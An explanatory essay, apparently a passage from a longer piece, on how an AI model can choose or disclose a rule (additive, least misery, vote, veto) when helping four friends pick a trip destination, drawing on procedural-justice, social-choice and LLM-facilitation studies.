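Whether people can see the rule and whether they choose it are separate questions. An assistant could tell the four friends that it went by the highest total but give them no say in choosing that rule. It could also let one friend set the rule in her own account and never mention it to the other three.

A group can end up by accident with a rule that only one person chose or even knows about. When Du told the models to leave the trade-off to the users, the models asked the user which approach to take. In the printed example, the person asking rated the additive choice, C, at 1 and the least-misery choice, D, at 4. If she alone answers, she has an obvious reason to choose least misery. The other person, who rated C at 9, may hear only that the assistant recommends D.

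### Reasons to state the rule and leave it to the group

Of the two cities that all four friends can afford, Lisbon has the higher total rating and Rome the higher minimum. The eight ratings can't settle which matters more, because that depends on what the friends think they owe one another. An assistant that only names a city has decided that question for them. Its answer also depends on which assistant they use and, to a lesser extent, on chance, since Du's models leaned towards different rules and sometimes changed their choice when asked again.

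If the assistant states its rule, the friends can check the choice against it. They can add up the ratings and confirm that Lisbon has the highest total, but they can't confirm that Lisbon "suits the group best". The fourth friend's rating of 3 already shows that she doesn't much like Lisbon, but once she knows the rule, she can argue that a total is the wrong standard for a trip that one of them will hardly enjoy. The statement has to be true, so it should come from the code that applied the rule and not from the model's account of its method.

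The argument for letting the friends choose the rule is that they have to live with the result and know things the ratings leave out, such as that the fourth friend gave way last year. Friends can reasonably tell one another "you pick", but they usually know the person they are asking. A group that asks an assistant to choose without naming a rule has agreed to a rule that nobody has specified.

### Does a say in the result make it seem fairer?

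Psychologists call the perceived fairness of a decision-making process *procedural justice*. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of influence over a process. *Process control* is influence over the evidence the decision-maker considers and the rules for interpreting it. *Outcome control* is the power to appeal against a result or change it afterwards.

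Lee and colleagues tested outcome control with 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. The groups divided real snacks, worth one to five dollars each, and kept what they got. Participants entered how much they wanted each item, and Spliddit, a website that runs fair-division algorithms, allocated the snacks. They rated the fairness of the result three times: right after the allocation, after an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's wishes and items, and after a discussion in which they could change the allocation.

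Explaining the algorithm's idea of fairness did not by itself raise fairness ratings. The table raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. Being able to change the result raised perceived fairness throughout. Groups used the discussion to move items around in ways that suited them better than the algorithm's allocation.

The three stages always came in the same order, so part of the last gain could have come from the discussion itself rather than from the power to change the outcome. The experiment also used snacks, which a group can divide, unlike a destination. It more directly supports letting the friends swap Lisbon for Rome than letting them pick a rule (process control). Lee and colleagues describe how to distribute process control among group members as an open research problem, and *The Fairness Fair* (2023) treats how much taking part improves people's perception of fairness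 as an unanswered question.

Work on decisions about individuals suggests the same. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) found that people thought a procedure was fairer when they could contest its decision. Explanations improved a separate judgment, whether people thought they had received adequate information. The study found no evidence that human oversight helped.

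All of this evidence concerns how fair a decision seems. Research on procedural justice has also found that people can accept an unfavourable result as fair if they think the procedure was fair. A company could exploit this by offering a group a choice between two rules that both lead to the company's most profitable hotel, and the group might well feel better treated.

### Effort and understanding

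Asking the friends to choose a rule takes time, and for a takeaway they may be better off with an arbitrary choice and a quicker dinner. They can avoid being asked every time by answering once for each kind of decision.

A more serious worry is that people may not understand the rules well enough to choose between them. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tested this with 271 people recruited online. Each participant saw restaurant recommendations made by one rule (additive, least misery or approval voting) for invented groups of five friends, one of whom had different tastes from the rest. A third of the participants saw only the ratings and the recommendation, a third also read one sentence explaining why the rule picked the restaurant, and a third got both the sentence and a bar chart.

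After six practice examples, the participants answered six questions about new groups. Two asked what the rule would recommend, two asked which change would alter a given recommendation, and two asked whether a given recommendation was correct.

| | Predicting the recommendation | Finding what would change it | Judging whether it was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 52% | 82% |
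| One sentence | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Sentence and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

On average, people answered 72% of the questions correctly. The explanations made no significant difference to these scores or to how well people thought they understood the rule. But people understood least misery better than approval voting, and those who saw the additive rule were more confident than those who saw approval voting. Confidence fell after the questions, which suggests that some people had overestimated their understanding.

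Guessing would give 50% on the questions in the last column, so the 82% there is less impressive than it looks. The other two kinds of question had at least four possible answers. Still, people who read nothing about their rule had evidently worked out much of it from six examples. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that participants settled for a good enough understanding and ignored the rest. The sentences may also have been poor explanations. Under least misery, participants read that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant, which doesn't describe the rule and is false whenever every restaurant got a low rating from someone in the group.

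The middle column matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision, because she needs to know what would have changed it. People answered about half of these questions correctly and took nearly two minutes on each. An assistant can work this out for them by showing each outcome and who loses by it, so nobody has to know what "least misery" means.

People who understand a rule can exploit it by exaggerating their ratings. If all four friends reported 10 for the city they prefer and 0 for the other, Lisbon would win by 30 to 10, and the additive rule would work like a majority vote, three against one. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that when a procedure has three or more possible outcomes and leaves nothing to chance, either one person controls the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

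Keeping the rule secret would be a weak defence, because people would guess at it, and the friend who guessed best would have an advantage. Lee and colleagues note that people who don't know how a decision-maker works may form false beliefs about it and adjust their answers accordingly, which can itself produce unfair results.

### When the friends vote on the rule

Suppose the assistant shows the friends the outcome of each rule and asks which rule they want. The first three rated Lisbon 9, 8 and 8, and Rome 7, 7 and 6. If each friend thinks only of her own trip, those three vote for the additive rule, which wins three to one. The vote on the rule then gives the same result as a majority vote between the two cities, and least misery does not protect the fourth friend.

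This can happen even if the friends aren't unusually selfish. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies showing that in many real cases voters prefer the voting rules that benefit their favourite candidate.

The vote did differ from the assistant's silent choice, however, because the three friends had to look at the fourth friend's 3 before they overruled it. If one of the three changes her mind, the vote is tied, and if two do, Rome wins. Showing them the outcomes lets them take the fourth friend into account, but it doesn't oblige them to.

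If the friends can't agree on a rule, they need another rule to settle the disagreement. The table shows what happens when each friend judges a rule by her rating of the city it leads to.

| How the friends choose the rule | Additive rule (Lisbon) | Least misery (Rome) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 1 vote | Additive |
| Highest total of ratings | 28 | 26 | Additive |
| Highest minimum rating | 3 | 6 | Least misery |
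| Unanimous agreement | 1 objects | 3 object | Neither |

If the friends use the additive rule to choose among rules, the additive rule wins, whatever their ratings. Its city has the highest total on the list, so no city picked by another rule can have a higher one. Least misery also wins by its own standard, because its city has the highest minimum rating. A friend who doubts that totals are the right standard has no reason to be persuaded by the additive rule's total, and adding another level of voting would only repeat the problem.

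In practice, groups stop this regress by agreeing unanimously on a procedure or by accepting that one person decides, such as whoever organises the trip. Both work because people accept them, and a calculation can't produce that acceptance.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem, which Barile and colleagues cite as a reason not to expect one best rule, might seem to show that the search for a fair rule is hopeless. It proves that no method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

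- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the members order those two.
- No member's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle, which gives no overall ranking. Suppose one person ranks Lisbon above Rome above Oslo, a second ranks Rome above Oslo above Lisbon, and a third ranks Oslo above Lisbon above Rome. Lisbon beats Rome two to one, Rome beats Oslo two to one, and Oslo beats Lisbon two to one.

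The theorem doesn't apply to the friends' final choice, because only two cities are left, and majority voting meets all four conditions when there are two options. It doesn't apply to rules that use comparable ratings either, and these can meet the same conditions. Both the additive rule and least misery work with any table of ratings. If everybody rates one city above another, that city has the higher total and the higher minimum. Both rules compare two cities using only the ratings of those two, and neither lets one person decide alone. The friends therefore have more than one acceptable rule, whereas the difficulty Arrow described was that no rule met all the conditions.

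However, the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each person's ratings have their own scale and can't be compared with anyone else's.

### Picking a rule by consistency

Berker and colleagues try to choose between rules without asking anybody which they prefer. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has three steps:

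1. It divides the voters at random into two groups.
2. It applies each candidate rule to both groups separately and measures how much the two results differ.
3. After repeating this for many random divisions, it picks the rule whose results differed least on average.

In symbols, if $\sigma^{(1)}$ and $\sigma^{(2)}$ are the preferences of the two random groups and $d$ measures the difference between two rankings, the method picks from a set of rules $R$

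$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,d\big(f(\sigma^{(1)}),\, f(\sigma^{(2)})\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random divisions. The measure $d$ counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and a tie in either ranking counts as half.

In one example, three equal blocs of voters rank the options a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, c, a. Counting first places separates the options clearly, because two blocs put a first, one puts b first and none puts c first. Counting last places gives a three-way tie, since each option comes last for one bloc. Two random halves of the voters will usually agree more when first places are counted, so the method picks that rule.

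Berker and colleagues also tried the method on reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. Averaging the scores gave the most consistent results, with a difference of 0.364 between the two halves. On this scale, 0 means identical rankings, and two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5. Ranking proposals by their lowest score, which is the least misery rule, gave 0.444, the worst of the six methods they tried.

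The example of the four friends shows why least misery does badly. They can be divided into two groups in seven ways. Under least misery, the group with the fourth friend always gets Rome and the other always gets Lisbon, so the groups disagree all seven times. Under the additive rule, the groups agree once and disagree four times, and one group ties in the other two cases. The method therefore picks the additive rule, which chooses Lisbon. A plain majority vote would be more consistent than either rule, with three agreements, three ties and one disagreement.

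Least misery loses here because its result depends on one person. For telescope proposals that is a fault, since the reviewers stand in for a larger pool of astronomers, and a result that depends on who happened to review a proposal is partly luck. The four friends are the whole group going, so a rule that gives a different answer when the fourth friend is missing is working as it should.

The method has advantages where the voters are a sample. A formal procedure for picking the rule makes it harder for a powerful person to change the rules to suit herself, and Berker and colleagues can restrict the candidates to rules with properties that people want. But somebody still has to choose the candidates and how to measure the difference, so the regress remains.

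If the rule changes to fit the ratings, a member who raises her opinion of an option can also make the method switch to a rule under which that option does worse. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen with any rule-picking method that treats voters equally and that turns the chosen rule upside down whenever every ranking is turned upside down. In their experiments, it was typically rare.

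### Arrangements between silence and a vote

An assistant could have a *disclosed default*, a rule that it uses unless the group asks for another, and mention it in every recommendation. For the friends, it might write that Lisbon has the highest total and that Rome would leave nobody below 6. That one sentence shows the group which rule it used. Whoever set the default, usually the developer, still chooses the rule, and people who are content with a good enough answer will seldom change it. Naming the alternative helps more than naming the rule, because it gives the fourth friend, or another friend who sympathizes, something specific to ask for.

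The friends could also agree on a rule before anyone proposes a city. Suppose a friend expects to face choices like this one and is equally likely to be any of the four. Under the additive rule, she would rate the trip 7 on average, with a one in four chance of a 3. Under least misery, she would average 6.5 and never get less than 6. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person in her position would go by the average. The philosopher John Rawls, writing about the basic institutions of a society, argued that people would protect whoever ended up worst off. Friends can reasonably disagree about which rule to choose too, but they would not yet have a proposed city to defend.

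Old friends seldom know so little about one another. Someone who always wants the opposite of what the others want will know this before the group agrees on a rule, and will favour least misery for that reason. Also, an early agreement protects the fourth friend only if everyone must consent to changing it. Otherwise the other three could drop least misery as soon as they saw that it led to Rome.

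The assistant might instead ask only when the rules disagree, as in the booking procedure, which saves effort but depends on which rules it compares. It could also ask only if the choice of rule would change at least one member's rating of the outcome by three points or more. It would then ask the friends about their trip, because the fourth friend rates Rome three points above Lisbon. The friends would still have to answer, and their vote would again be three to one unless they had agreed on something else, such as using the additive rule one year and least misery the next.

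A veto gives more protection, but every member would have one. The fourth friend could block Lisbon, and the first could then block Rome, which would leave all four at home. Whoever minds staying home least would have the strongest position. Vetoes work better with a long list. If four people take turns striking one of five cities, exactly one city remains, and each person can avoid her least favorite by striking it. A milder version would let any member demand one reconsideration but not block the result, which is close to the appeal that Lee and colleagues include under outcome control.

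For a takeaway, a disclosed default is probably enough. For the trip, an early agreement that can be changed only if all four agree seems best to me of these arrangements, because it protects anyone who later disagrees without letting that person dictate the choice.

### Helping the group decide for itself

An assistant can also leave the choice to the friends and only help them discuss it, as a human facilitator would. Two experiments tested this with *hidden profile* tasks, in which each member gets only some of the facts and the group must pool them to identify the best option.

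Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose a city for a sporting event in a ten-minute chat. Each of three invented cities had ten facts, which the researchers scored as +1, 0 or −1. The best city scored 6 in total and the runner-up 2, but the facts each person received made the runner-up look best. Groups got no help, one message encouraging them to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had the facts.

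Compared with groups without help, groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the thirty facts, and more of them had every member contribute something new (61% against 39%). Their decisions didn't improve, though. The best city won in 31% of groups without help, 21% with the single message, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with GPT-4o, and these differences were not statistically significant. If the groups with GPT-4o had scored the facts that came up, 63% would have chosen the best city. Members seem to have given more weight to facts about the runner-up, which everyone had favoured at the start.

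*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for a university post. GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in only when it judged that a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument against an early favourite would help. It messaged all three members together in some groups and each member privately in others, and it didn't know the right answer either. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without help (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with each kind of help. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with help, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true effect could be small or very large.

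The second experiment had smaller groups and a newer model, and its participants didn't all start out favouring the same wrong candidate. Córdova and colleagues also told participants to combine the facts by counting each candidate's "exceptional" ratings, and checked that they had understood, so a group that pooled its facts had little left to argue about. But this instruction alone can't have been enough, because groups without help did about equally badly in both experiments.

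Part of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the facilitated groups wrote about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously. It is easy to tell whether agreement helped in a hiring task with a right answer, but the choice between Lisbon and Rome has none. A facilitator that persuades the fourth friend to accept Lisbon may have helped her see its attractions or merely worn her down. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether facilitation helps when there is no correct answer.

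Drawing out quiet members is the benefit most likely to carry over, but how the assistant does this affects what people think of it. Participants rated the shared facilitator above the private one on all eight questions, and the difference was significant on seven. Some participants who got private messages disliked that the model wrote something different to each member. An assistant that asks about budgets in private should probably tell the whole group that it is doing so.
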